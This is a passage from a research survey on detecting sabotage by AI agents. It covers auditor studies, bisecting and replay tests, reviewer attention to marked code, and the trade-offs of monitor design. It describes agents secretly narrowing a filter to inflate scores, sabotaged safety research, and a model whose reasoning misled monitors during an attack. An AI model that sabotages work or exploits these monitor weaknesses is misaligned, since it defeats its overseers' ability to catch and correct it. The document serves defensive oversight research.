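An auditor can miss sabotage for three reasons, and the fix rate doesn't distinguish between them:

- The auditor does not understand the experiment well enough to judge it, perhaps because it is complicated or requires specialist knowledge.
- The auditor understands the experiment but never finds the relevant place, because the sabotage is spread across the code or consists of something missing.
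- The auditor finds the place but decides that the choice is acceptable or an honest mistake.

Better pointers would help mainly with the second problem. In the subliminal learning example, a tool could highlight the line that sets the amount of training data, but the auditor might still think the number is reasonable.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) studied the third problem almost in isolation. They took experiment designs from published papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw. The edit typically changed only 2% of the text, so a model shown both versions had little trouble finding the difference. The model had to choose the sounder design, and its answer counted as correct only if it chose that design in both orders.

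Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on about 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. On pairs where Opus 4.6 chose correctly in one order but preferred the flawed design in the other, its explanation of the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time. In other cases, models named a flaw and then dismissed it as standard practice, or treated a detailed description as a sign of rigour.

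These figures probably overstate how well a model would judge real research, which comes without a sound version to compare against. When models rated each design separately, Claude Opus 5 rated the sounder one higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But some of the models' apparent mistakes may be defensible, since Ebadian and colleagues estimate that only 86% of the pairs contain a clear and important flaw.

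Telling a model that one design had a flaw improved its results on difficult pairs, and naming the type of flaw helped further. Having an auditor report the suspicions it dismissed as well as those it kept could therefore be useful, though the list would be longer and include more benign distractors.

### New research without a known answer

Nine codebases are too few for precise comparisons. With one or two sabotaged versions of each, a single version makes up between 6% and 11% of the sabotaged set, so the difference between top-5 rates of 53% and 54% is not meaningful. The codebases also come from known papers, so a model that remembers a paper's result may notice that the code contradicts it, which would not be possible with new research. The developers found that auditors missed some sabotage written by models of similar ability.

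In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) started from ten new research questions to avoid published results. A human researcher stood in for a misaligned AI and produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged projects. The auditors received the final report, the code and a log of file changes and commands. The 25 human auditors had 90 minutes per project and received two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. They could also run experiments and use AI assistants. The model auditors worked alone and could not run experiments.

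| Auditor | AUROC | Sabotages fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People assisted by language models | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |

The human AUROC was not significantly better than chance, and the models' advantage over people is also uncertain because there were so few projects. The human auditors had to use assistants from before June 2026, so a person using a newer model might do better. The identification rates are not directly comparable with the earlier fix rates, because most of these projects contained several sabotages and the auditors had to find each one.

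Auditors who correctly diagnosed a problem did not always conclude that the project was sabotaged. Three people audited a project in which the researcher had left out the method that would have worked. One identified exactly what was missing, but all three put the probability of sabotage below 50%. Shenoy and colleagues count a diagnosis as correct regardless of the auditor's confidence in it, so even when a report contains a correct diagnosis, a team reading it might not know which of the five suggestions to act on.

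Auditors who found one sabotage could also miss others in the same project. In another project, four of five auditors fully identified one of the three sabotages that mattered most and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two. Across all the projects, 13 of the 33 sabotages still lacked a full diagnosis after Shenoy and colleagues combined every human and AI report.

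## Testing a suspected step by changing it and rerunning

A model's claim that step 61 caused the harm is a suspicion until someone tests it. To test it, an investigator restores everything to its state just before the step, replaces the step with a correct one and lets the work continue. The investigator then compares the outcome with what happens when the original step is kept. This comparison tests whether the step meets the definition of a decisive error. Programmers have tested code this way for decades, and researchers have recently adapted the method to AI agents.

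### Bisecting and delta debugging

Suppose the agent in the invented case had saved its work in 40 commits. The team knows that the pipeline scored every case before the first commit and skips some after the last. Git, a system for tracking versions of code, has a command called bisect that searches for the commit responsible. It loads a version near the middle of the range, and a person or a script tests it. If that version works, the fault came later. If it fails, the fault is in that commit or an earlier one. Each test roughly halves the number of suspects:

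40 → 20 → 10 → 5 → 3 → 2 → 1

Six tests are always enough, because 2⁶ = 64 is more than 40. The number of tests grows slowly with the size of the range, so a range of about 22,000 commits needs only about 15.

The procedure is the same as halving a log with a model as judge, but here each decision comes from running the code. The limit of six still holds only if a single commit is at fault and the test is reliable. Git can skip any versions that don't run, but if the faulty commit is among them, the search may end with a list of suspects.

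Bisecting stops at a commit, which may contain hundreds of changed lines. Delta debugging can narrow the search further. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, developed it after a new release of the debugging program GDB stopped working with Zeller's own software. The release had changed 178,000 lines. Delta debugging applies some of the changes to the old version, tests the result and keeps narrowing down the set that causes the failure. With eight changes, of which number 7 is at fault, the search goes like this:

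| Test | Changes applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Works |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails |
| 3 | 5, 6 | Works |
| 4 | 7, 8 | Fails |
| 5 | 7 | Fails, so change 7 is the cause |

In GDB, the method found the one change responsible within a few hours.

Sometimes each half of the changes works alone but the two fail together. The method then searches one half while keeping the other applied, and afterwards does the reverse. In another of Zeller's examples, it takes seven tests to find that changes 3 and 6 cause a failure only in combination. This is useful against sabotage split between two edits, because bisecting would find only the later edit that completed the fault.

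Many combinations of changes don't produce a working program, for instance because one change uses a function that another adds. Zeller's method then tries smaller groups, and it can keep related changes together to avoid the problem. It also doesn't always find the smallest possible cause, because it accepts a result if removing any single remaining change makes the failure disappear, even though the failure might still occur if two were removed at once.

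In the invented case, delta debugging could narrow the 600 changed lines to the altered filter condition, but the team would first need a test that detects the skipped cases.

### Why one rerun of an agent proves little

Unlike a typical program, an agent may give a different result when rerun without changes. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took 54 successful agent runs and reran each task three times, changing nothing. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, 85 of the 162 reruns failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that hosted models vary even at this setting because of rounding and the way providers batch requests.

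An agent can succeed by chance after a useless correction, just as it can fail by chance on a task it has already solved, so the team needs several reruns with the correction and several without it. Suppose the team restarts the invented run at step 61 ten times with the original edit and ten times with a correct filter. A rerun succeeds if the finished pipeline scores every case.

| Step 61 | Successes | Failures |
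|---|---|---|
| Original edit | 2 | 8 |
| Correct filter | 8 | 2 |

The agent might have noticed and repaired its own edit in two of the original reruns, and broken the filter again in two of the corrected ones. The estimated effect of the correction is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. If the correction made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 80 points.

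Rerunning each version only once would give much weaker evidence. Suppose the true success rates are 20% for the original and 80% for the corrected version. The team would see the original fail and the corrected version succeed only 64% of the time. If the correction is useless and both rates are 20%, the team would still see that result 16% of the time.

Both sets of reruns also have to start at the same step. Shah points out that restarting an agent regenerates every later step, including the one that matters. If the team restarts the invented run at step 40, the agent gets another chance to write the filter properly, so step 40 may seem responsible even if it was irrelevant. Shah therefore restarts from many steps and chooses the latest one at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. So far, Shah has validated this rule only on small artificial models with a known cause.

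### Replay experiments with agents

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the most careful comparison. Its agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop, where a program can restore any earlier state exactly. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs, which average 66 steps, and choose one action to replace in each run. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own action.

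In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models' corrections had very different effects:

| Correction | Successes after it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order at step 34 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
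| Look up a different order at step 34 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last correction made things worse. A test without the unchanged reruns would have shown only that it didn't help.

Across all 62 failures, 55.8% of reruns succeeded after corrections by Grok 4.7, the best-performing model. This was 51.3 percentage points more than with the original actions. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant, so the ranking means little. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded, probably because many restarts came before the mistake. An investigator who ignored this would wrongly conclude that many useless corrections had fixed the run.

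Three other studies use different designs:

- Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, divide a run into separate attempts at the task. For each attempt, a model suggests where it went wrong and edits the plan or instruction at that point. The agents then run three times from there, and the suggestion counts as validated if at least two runs succeed.
- Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a model propose three corrections for each step and regenerate what follows. A step counts as responsible if any of its corrections leads to success.
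- Luan and colleagues feed the agents their recorded responses and tool results up to a suspicious step. They then add an instruction based on what looks wrong there and let the run continue live.

| Study | Result | Comparison with unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 18% to 28% of reruns succeeded on research tasks, 49% on mathematics | None |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | 555 of 1,299 failures repaired (42.7%) | None |
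| Luan and colleagues | 20.1% of 536 failures repaired in one attempt | 6.9% repaired by up to three full reruns |
| Canale and Soulis | 55.8% of reruns succeeded for the best model | Same step, original action |

These rates come from different tasks and agents, so they don't show which method is best. The missing comparisons also make two of the results hard to interpret. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of unchanged reruns. A useless correction would then pass Ma and colleagues' two-out-of-three rule about 10% of the time. Under Bonagiri and colleagues' rule, three useless corrections would produce at least one success 49% of the time if the later steps vary that much.

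Bonagiri and colleagues also often could not run the rest of a task after making a correction. On search tasks, they had a model predict whether the correction would have worked, so the result is closer to an opinion than an experiment. The prompt for proposing corrections included the right answer as a reference, and leaving it out lowered the score by 21 percentage points on a set of hard search questions.

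Luan and colleagues' comparison gives better evidence that location matters. Intervening at a suspicious step repaired 20.1% of failures, compared with 3.7% at a random step and 1.3% at the last step. However, only the suspicious step came with specific repair instructions, so some of the gain may come from better instructions rather than a better choice of step.

A failed correction is also hard to interpret. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, a model blamed an agent for not finding a file and told it to open the file, which it had already done. The agent obeyed and the run still failed, which counts against the diagnosis. In another case, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for that, so the failure doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right. Between 29% and 67% of the tests on research tasks were inconclusive, mostly because the agents could not carry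 out the correction.

### What the reruns cost

Testing all 156 steps of the invented run, with ten reruns on each side, would take 3,120 partial reruns, about as much work as 1,570 complete runs. Testing four suspects would take only 80 partial reruns, so it makes sense to choose the suspects first with a search that takes less work. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, avoids the reruns by having a model judge whether a correction would have worked, but that judgement is then untested.

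Replay may not improve the search much, either. When Chen and colleagues let an agent rerun the system to check suspect steps it had found in a log, the share of correctly identified steps rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. But their labels mark the point where failure became inevitable, and correcting another step might also have worked.

Developers also have to prepare for replay before anything goes wrong. They can't restart an agent from an ordinary message log alone, and Ma and colleagues report that adding checkpoints to two agent systems took considerable engineering. Bonagiri and colleagues required agents to record each step in a fixed format, including which earlier steps it depended on. On school mathematics problems, the agent's initial accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for a model that did not use this format.

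### How a rerun can mislead

A correction can work at a step other than the one where the fault began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 could repair the run. In the invented case, a command at step 58 that prints what each status value means might lead an honest agent to write the filter correctly. The successful rerun would show that step 58 was a good place to intervene, but the harmful edit would still be at step 61.

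Deliberate sabotage can cause the opposite error, where the test wrongly clears a harmful edit. If the team corrects step 61 and lets the agent continue, the agent may narrow the filter again at step 70, and the corrected reruns would then fail as often as the original ones. None of the agent experiments described here involved deliberate sabotage, so they can't show how often this would happen. The team could avoid the problem by changing only the suspected line in the finished code and testing the result, because the agent couldn't act again. This is probably the better test when the harm is in the code.

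Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose the agent narrows the filter and separately deletes some failed cases from the results file. The outcome of correcting one fault depends on how the two interact:

| How the faults interact | Correct only one | Correct both |
|---|---|---|
| Either fault is enough to skew the score | Still skewed | Sound |
| The score is skewed only if both are present | Sound | Sound |

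Testing one correction at a time would make both edits look harmless in the first situation and each look fully responsible in the second. Shah's method instead tries different combinations of steps and averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure. On an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, it gave them almost equal shares of responsibility, 0.44 and 0.45. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional step, so the method can test only a small sample of them on a long run.

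Outside systems make reruns difficult because the investigator often can't restore them to their original state. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run, because it was receiving too many requests. A rejection like this could make the rerun fail even if the correction was right. Some actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or publishing a software package, can't be undone, and repeating them could do new harm. Shah doesn't cover tools with such effects, and Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by simulating the whole office. An investigator could replace outside systems with recorded responses, but a corrected agent may make requests that nobody recorded.

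A rerun can succeed without fixing the original fault. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never found the weather records, but in one full rerun they guessed 30% from general patterns, and the automatic checker accepted the answer.

All of these methods need a way to tell a good outcome from a bad one. If sabotage passes every test the team has, the original and corrected runs will both look successful, so comparing them won't reveal it. In the invented case, a difference between the old and new pipelines' scores would be enough to show a problem, and delta debugging could then find the edit that caused it. Telling good outcomes from bad ones is much harder in new research, where honest choices also change the result and nobody knows what it should be.

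### What the test leaves open

If the ten reruns on each side match the example, the team has good evidence that the edit at step 61 caused the pipeline to skip cases. But the results would look the same whether the agent made the edit to raise the score or because it misunderstood the status values.

Restarting the agent just before step 61, without supplying any edit, would show how often it makes the same choice. If it narrows the filter in nine of ten attempts, the original edit was probably not a random slip. It could still be an honest mistake, since an agent that misreads the status values may misread them the same way every time.

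## How marked locations affect human reviewers

A marked step or line usually goes to a human reviewer, who has to decide whether to block the work, repair it or ignore the warning. The mark can save the reviewer from having to search, but it can also draw attention away from everything else. Most of the evidence comes from reviews of ordinary code with accidental bugs. In the two tests on sabotaged research projects, the human auditors all started from audits written by a model, so their scores don't show whether those audits helped.

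### Starting from an automated review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 issues in 12 programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs. The developers worked under three conditions:

- Manual: they had no help.
- Automated: they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own.
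- Complete: they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written it themselves but told the developers that it was automatic.

There were 24 reviews in each condition.

| | Manual | Automated | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Time, mean | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
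| Time, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Neither kind of help saved time, and the differences in time were not statistically significant. Even when a review was complete and correct, the developers still had to read its comments and check them against the code. The additional issues in the automated condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's other findings 1.6.

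ChatGPT's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers kept most of its comments. The developers found 50% of the issues in total, so they found only about one in seven of those ChatGPT had missed. If they had found half of the missed issues, matching the manual reviewers' rate, their total would have been about 71%.

Developers who were given an automated review each commented on about as many lines as manual reviewers did, but they chose the same lines as one another more often. In one program, three manual reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review raised three such issues. A team that assigns several people to a suspicious change would therefore benefit less from the extra reviewers if they all saw the same marks first.

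The experiment doesn't prove that the marks caused the misses. Issues that ChatGPT missed may also be harder for people to find, in which case the developers would have found fewer than half of them even without the marks. The automated review had almost no estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the sample is small, and the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to doubling them.

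An earlier experiment, *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), reached a different result. *Primers or Reminders?* tested whether an existing comment about a bug makes reviewers overlook other kinds. Among 85 developers, the comment reminded people of similar bugs they would otherwise have missed, and it did not make them less likely to find different ones. The two results may be compatible, because a single comment leaves nearly the whole change unexamined, whereas ChatGPT's reviews named about nine issues on average and may have looked complete.

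### When the mark is wrong

In the invented case, suppose a monitor marks an odd but harmless line in another file. The reviewer checks it, finds nothing wrong and approves the change. The wrong mark wasted a few minutes and, more seriously, may have led the reviewer to read the filter less carefully.

The figures from Tufano and colleagues give a rough idea of how accurate marks need to be. Assume that a reviewer finds a fault 50% of the time without help, always finds it if it is marked, and finds it 14% of the time if the marks are elsewhere. If the monitor marks the fault with probability *p*, then

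chance of finding the fault = *p* + 0.14 × (1 − *p*)

| Chance that the fault is marked | Chance that the reviewer finds it |
|---|---|
| 24% | 35% |
| 42% | 50% |
| 72% | 76% |

On these assumptions, marks that are right less than 42% of the time leave the reviewer worse off than no marks. The first row uses RCTA's accuracy at finding the exact faulty step in long transcripts, and the last uses the share of known bugs that Claude Opus 5 found in its first five comments on a pull request. Marks from a current code reviewer could therefore clearly help with ordinary bugs, while marks on long transcripts might do harm. But a reviewer who starts reading a few steps from the fault may still find it, so the first row is too pessimistic. The assumption that reviewers always accept a correct mark is too optimistic, since auditors of research code sometimes dismissed the right diagnosis.

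Older reviewing models were well below the break-even point. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, had ChatGPT-4 Turbo review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It raised about 2.4 times as many issues as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the issues they had raised. About 40% of its additional comments were meaningful, but a reviewer who read only the places it marked would have missed most of what the human reviewers found.

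None of these experiments moved a correct mark to the wrong place and measured what reviewers then missed. That would be the most direct test, and it would avoid the problem that unmarked issues may be harder to find.

### The order of the files

The order in which a review tool lists files can steer reviewers' attention even when nothing is marked. GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, to review a change of five short Java files. One file calculated discounts but left out customers at level 2, who should have received 10% according to its documentation. Another lacked a command to stop after calculating shipping to the UK, so the program went on to double the cost. The discount file came first and the shipping file last for 56 participants, and the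 two were swapped for the other 50.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing stop command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The researchers used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of finding a defect:

log(odds of finding the defect) = *a* + *b* × position + other factors

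Position is 0 if the file comes first and 1 if it comes last. The other factors include experience, time spent on the review and interruptions. For the discount defect, *b* was −0.96, so moving the file from first to last multiplied the odds by e^−0.96, or about 0.38. The raw counts give 0.36. The effect was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.85.

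For the shipping defect, the difference went in the same direction but was smaller and not statistically significant, so position might matter less for some defects rather than not at all. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% of them said position had not affected whether they found the discount defect, so reviewers probably can't be relied on to notice and correct for this bias.

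The effect is much harder to see in the later history of real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and checked whether the next pull request to change each file included a bug fix to it. This was true of 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The correlation between position and later fixes is statistically significant because the sample is huge, but at 0.022 it is very weak.

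Even this small difference may have little to do with attention. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and alphabetical order may put certain kinds of files last. The measure of bugs is also crude, because it relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in later commit descriptions and assumes that the earlier review missed something whenever the next change was a fix. The experiment is better evidence that order affects what reviewers find, while the project histories suggest that reordering files alone would not prevent many bugs.

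### Labels and highlighted tokens

A label can make people spend longer on a piece of code without making them read it differently. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers highlighted some segments and labelled them as a language model's output, with an invented prompt. Other participants saw the same segments without the label.

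Participants looked at labelled segments for longer. The largest increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line segment, while very short segments showed almost no difference. But the length of participants' eye movements did not change. Shorter movements usually accompany closer, line-by-line reading, so the researchers concluded that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, even though many said they had read it more carefully.

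Some of the extra time may have gone into using the prompt. Fourteen participants said they used it to understand the code or to check whether the code did what the prompt asked. Comparing the code with the prompt would be useful in the invented case, where the request for speed makes the narrowed filter look suspicious. But the study did not measure whether participants found the faults in the code, so it can't show whether the extra time helped. The label also named a source rather than a suspected fault, and people may respond differently to a specific warning.

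*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested much smaller marks. Thirty programmers tried to correct three short pieces of faulty code written by a model, with up to ten minutes for each. One version had no highlights. Another highlighted tokens the model had given a low probability when it wrote them. The third highlighted tokens that people were likely to edit, based on what six other programmers had changed in the same code.

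| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens did not help programmers. A model may give a new variable name a low probability only because many names would work, so these highlights often fell on correct code. One programmer ignored them because there were so many that they became noise. Programmers worked faster when likely edits were highlighted instead, but the improvement in tests passed was not statistically significant. The likely-edit highlights were also unusually good because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A monitor would not have those corrections for a new change.

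The better highlights don't seem to have reduced programmers' edits to unmarked tokens. Programmers who saw these highlights changed 13% of the unmarked tokens. Working back from the published averages, programmers without highlights changed about 13% of the same tokens. They changed 21% of tokens overall, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed editing. However, the highlights covered most of the obvious errors, so there was little else to find.

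One task showed a slight sign of overreliance on highlights. Deleting the only highlighted character made the code pass every test but left it wrong in a rare case. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight made this mistake, compared with two of the eleven without highlights, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

### Before or after an unaided reading

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automated review only after the reviewer has finished a manual one. This order should preserve the reviewer's own search and still add the model's findings, but their experiment didn't test it. The supporting evidence comes from research on other topics. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read consumer reviews of products and an AI summary, and the summary influenced their opinions more when they saw it first. The consumer reviews had about the same influence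 in either position. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI recommendations when they made a provisional decision first.

Few people would have time to read a 500,000-token transcript before seeing where a monitor had flagged it. As a compromise, a reviewer could read the code change without marks, write down any concerns and then open the marked transcript. Alternatively, only one of two reviewers could receive the marks. None of the studies described here tested either arrangement.

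Fregnan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both suggest showing risky files first, which is a natural response to the effect of file position. This would help if the risk score put the sabotaged file near the top, but if the score put that file last, the reviewer might be less likely to find the sabotage than with a random order. The position experiment moved files without telling participants that any were risky, so it can't show how people would treat a file that a tool had ranked as safe. Giving each reviewer a different order would at least prevent all of them from reaching the same file last, but this too is untested.

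### Evidence and several candidates

Reviewers often want to know why a tool has marked something. Programmers in the highlighting experiment complained that they couldn't tell from a highlight alone whether to delete, add to or rewrite the code. Quoting evidence beside the mark would help, but it can also make people too confident.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface for checking a web-browsing agent's answers. The interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to highlighted passages and screenshots. Twelve participants used both this interface and a plain record of the run.

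| | Plain record | Linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence out of 7 when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement in accuracy is too small to mean much with twelve participants. The increase in misplaced confidence is larger and more worrying, because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask for a second opinion. One possible cause is the green check mark beside each requirement that the agent appeared to have met. The marks were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. In an earlier experiment from the same work, a participant accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

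This would be a particular problem with sabotage, since the agent may have written a plausible reason for the harmful step. Quoting the original instruction and the jump in the score beside the filter edit would probably be safer than quoting the agent's explanation, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of evidence. Linked evidence helps more clearly when people only need to find information. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about agent runs in an average of 90 seconds with a structured display and 145 seconds with an ordinary dashboard.

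*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which showing reviewers AI-written patches lengthened reviews, because reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches. The slowdown disappeared in a second trial that showed the patches to the developers who wrote the code but collapsed them for reviewers. A tool for overseers could similarly show the location and evidence first and open the proposed fix only on request.

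Showing several candidate locations makes the list more likely to include the right one, as it did with Claude Opus 5's comments on pull requests. But the reviewer still has to recognize the right candidate, and may give too much weight to the first. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyses this mathematically for an algorithm that shortlists items and a person who picks one. If the person treats the algorithm's ranking as correct and only adds errors of their own, the two together always do worse than the algorithm alone, however long the list is.

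Real reviewers also bring their own knowledge, so the result describes an extreme case. It suggests hiding the ranks or shuffling the candidates so that the reviewer has to judge each one separately. But a reviewer who stops early may then never reach the monitor's best guess. An experiment could give reviewers the same five marked places in a faulty change, ranked for some and shuffled for others, and count how many find the fault. None of the studies here ran this experiment, even with ordinary bugs.

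## Choosing between a flag on the whole record and a marked place

The choice between flagging a whole run and marking a place in it depends largely on how best to use reviewers' limited reading time. A flag on the whole run leaves the reviewer to find the fault alone, but a wrong mark can lead the reviewer away from it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures that AI companies have disclosed. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. OpenAI escalates between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding runs for review.

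### The case for judging the whole record

Evidence of sabotage can be scattered across a run. In the invented case, the filter gets narrower, the score jumps, and the agent's final summary might leave out the filter. Each of these has an innocent explanation. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is sabotaged and that each clue is ten times as common in sabotaged runs as in honest ones. If the clues are independent, then after all three

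odds of sabotage = 1/999 × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 1

One clue raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to about 1%, and all three together raise it to about 50%. The real probability would be lower than 50% because a narrower filter tends to make the score jump, so those two clues are partly the same evidence. Still, a run can deserve attention even if none of its steps would on its own.

A monitor can read the whole run and still report a single step. Reporting one step doesn't work when no single step contains the harm, for instance because the agent spread the damage over several edits or left out a necessary test. The monitor then has to flag the whole run or list several places.

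Context also helps a reviewer judge intent. A reviewer who sees only step 61 can repair the filter but can't tell whether the agent later told the team about it. However, context includes the agent's own account of its actions, which can mislead a monitor. Anthropic used its 2026 security incidents to test new monitors that read the agent's reasoning. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool output without this context were much more likely to read it as evidence of a real system than the model had been during the attack. A team could run a monitor with and without the agent's reasoning and have a person review the runs where the verdicts differ.

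A judgement on the whole record can also cover harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic has used a method called hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. The monitor receives a description of potential harms, along with instructions to flag overtly harmful use that the description doesn't cover. But a summary of the invented run could accurately state that the agent "optimized case selection" without giving a reader any reason to look at the filter.

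### The case for marking a place

A marked step gives people a claim they can test. If a monitor marks step 61 as making the pipeline skip failed cases, a programmer can check this by running the old and new filters on ten cases. If the monitor only flags the whole run as probably sabotaged, and a reviewer finds nothing after an hour of reading, nobody knows whether the monitor raised a false alarm or the reviewer missed the fault. Marks are therefore easier to dispute, and developers can learn from the disputes how often the monitor is right.

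The check isn't always quick, though. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz described getting several comments from it that seemed wrong at first. Trębacz had written the code, and still needed an hour of close investigation to see that the reviewer was right. Someone with five minutes for each mark would probably have dismissed those comments, especially if somebody else had written the code.

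Marked steps are also useful for training monitors. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) trains a monitor to judge unfinished runs by web-browsing agents. A run that ends in failure may have been on track for a long time, so the training data marks the key step at which each failed run went wrong. In scoring, stopping a failed run counts as a detection only at or after the key step, and stopping a successful run always counts as a false alarm. In the invented case, a monitor trained only on the outcome might learn to treat the 60 honest steps before the edit as suspicious. Marking the key step avoids this if the label is right, but annotators often disagree about which step to mark.

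Using marks to train the agent itself is riskier, because the agent might learn to avoid being marked instead of avoiding harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's training environments, which Anthropic modified so that training would not give a model an incentive to evade the new monitoring. Penalizing an agent for verdicts on whole runs carries the same risk, but a mark gives the agent more precise feedback about what to change.

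### When a finding is worth showing

Every finding that a monitor shows takes up somebody's time. Trębacz and colleagues weigh this cost against the benefit:

value of showing a finding = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The finding is worth showing if the value is positive. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which that happens:

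P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm does damage worth another 10, for example by interrupting other work.

| Finding | Cost saved if it is right | Show it if the chance that it is right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in a code comment | 2 minutes | Never worth showing |
| An ordinary bug | 2 hours | 12% |
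| A sabotaged evaluation | 1,000 hours | 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 |

OpenAI tuned its deployed reviewer for precision, accepting that it would miss some bugs, because people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive, and by October 2025 the reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

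These figures suggest that programmers find the comments useful, but they are only a rough guide to precision. A programmer may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a correct comment that looks wrong. The figures also don't count faults the reviewer missed. OpenAI saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which is better evidence about missed faults, but only those that somebody eventually noticed. A reviewer could get the same response from programmers without ever catching sabotage.

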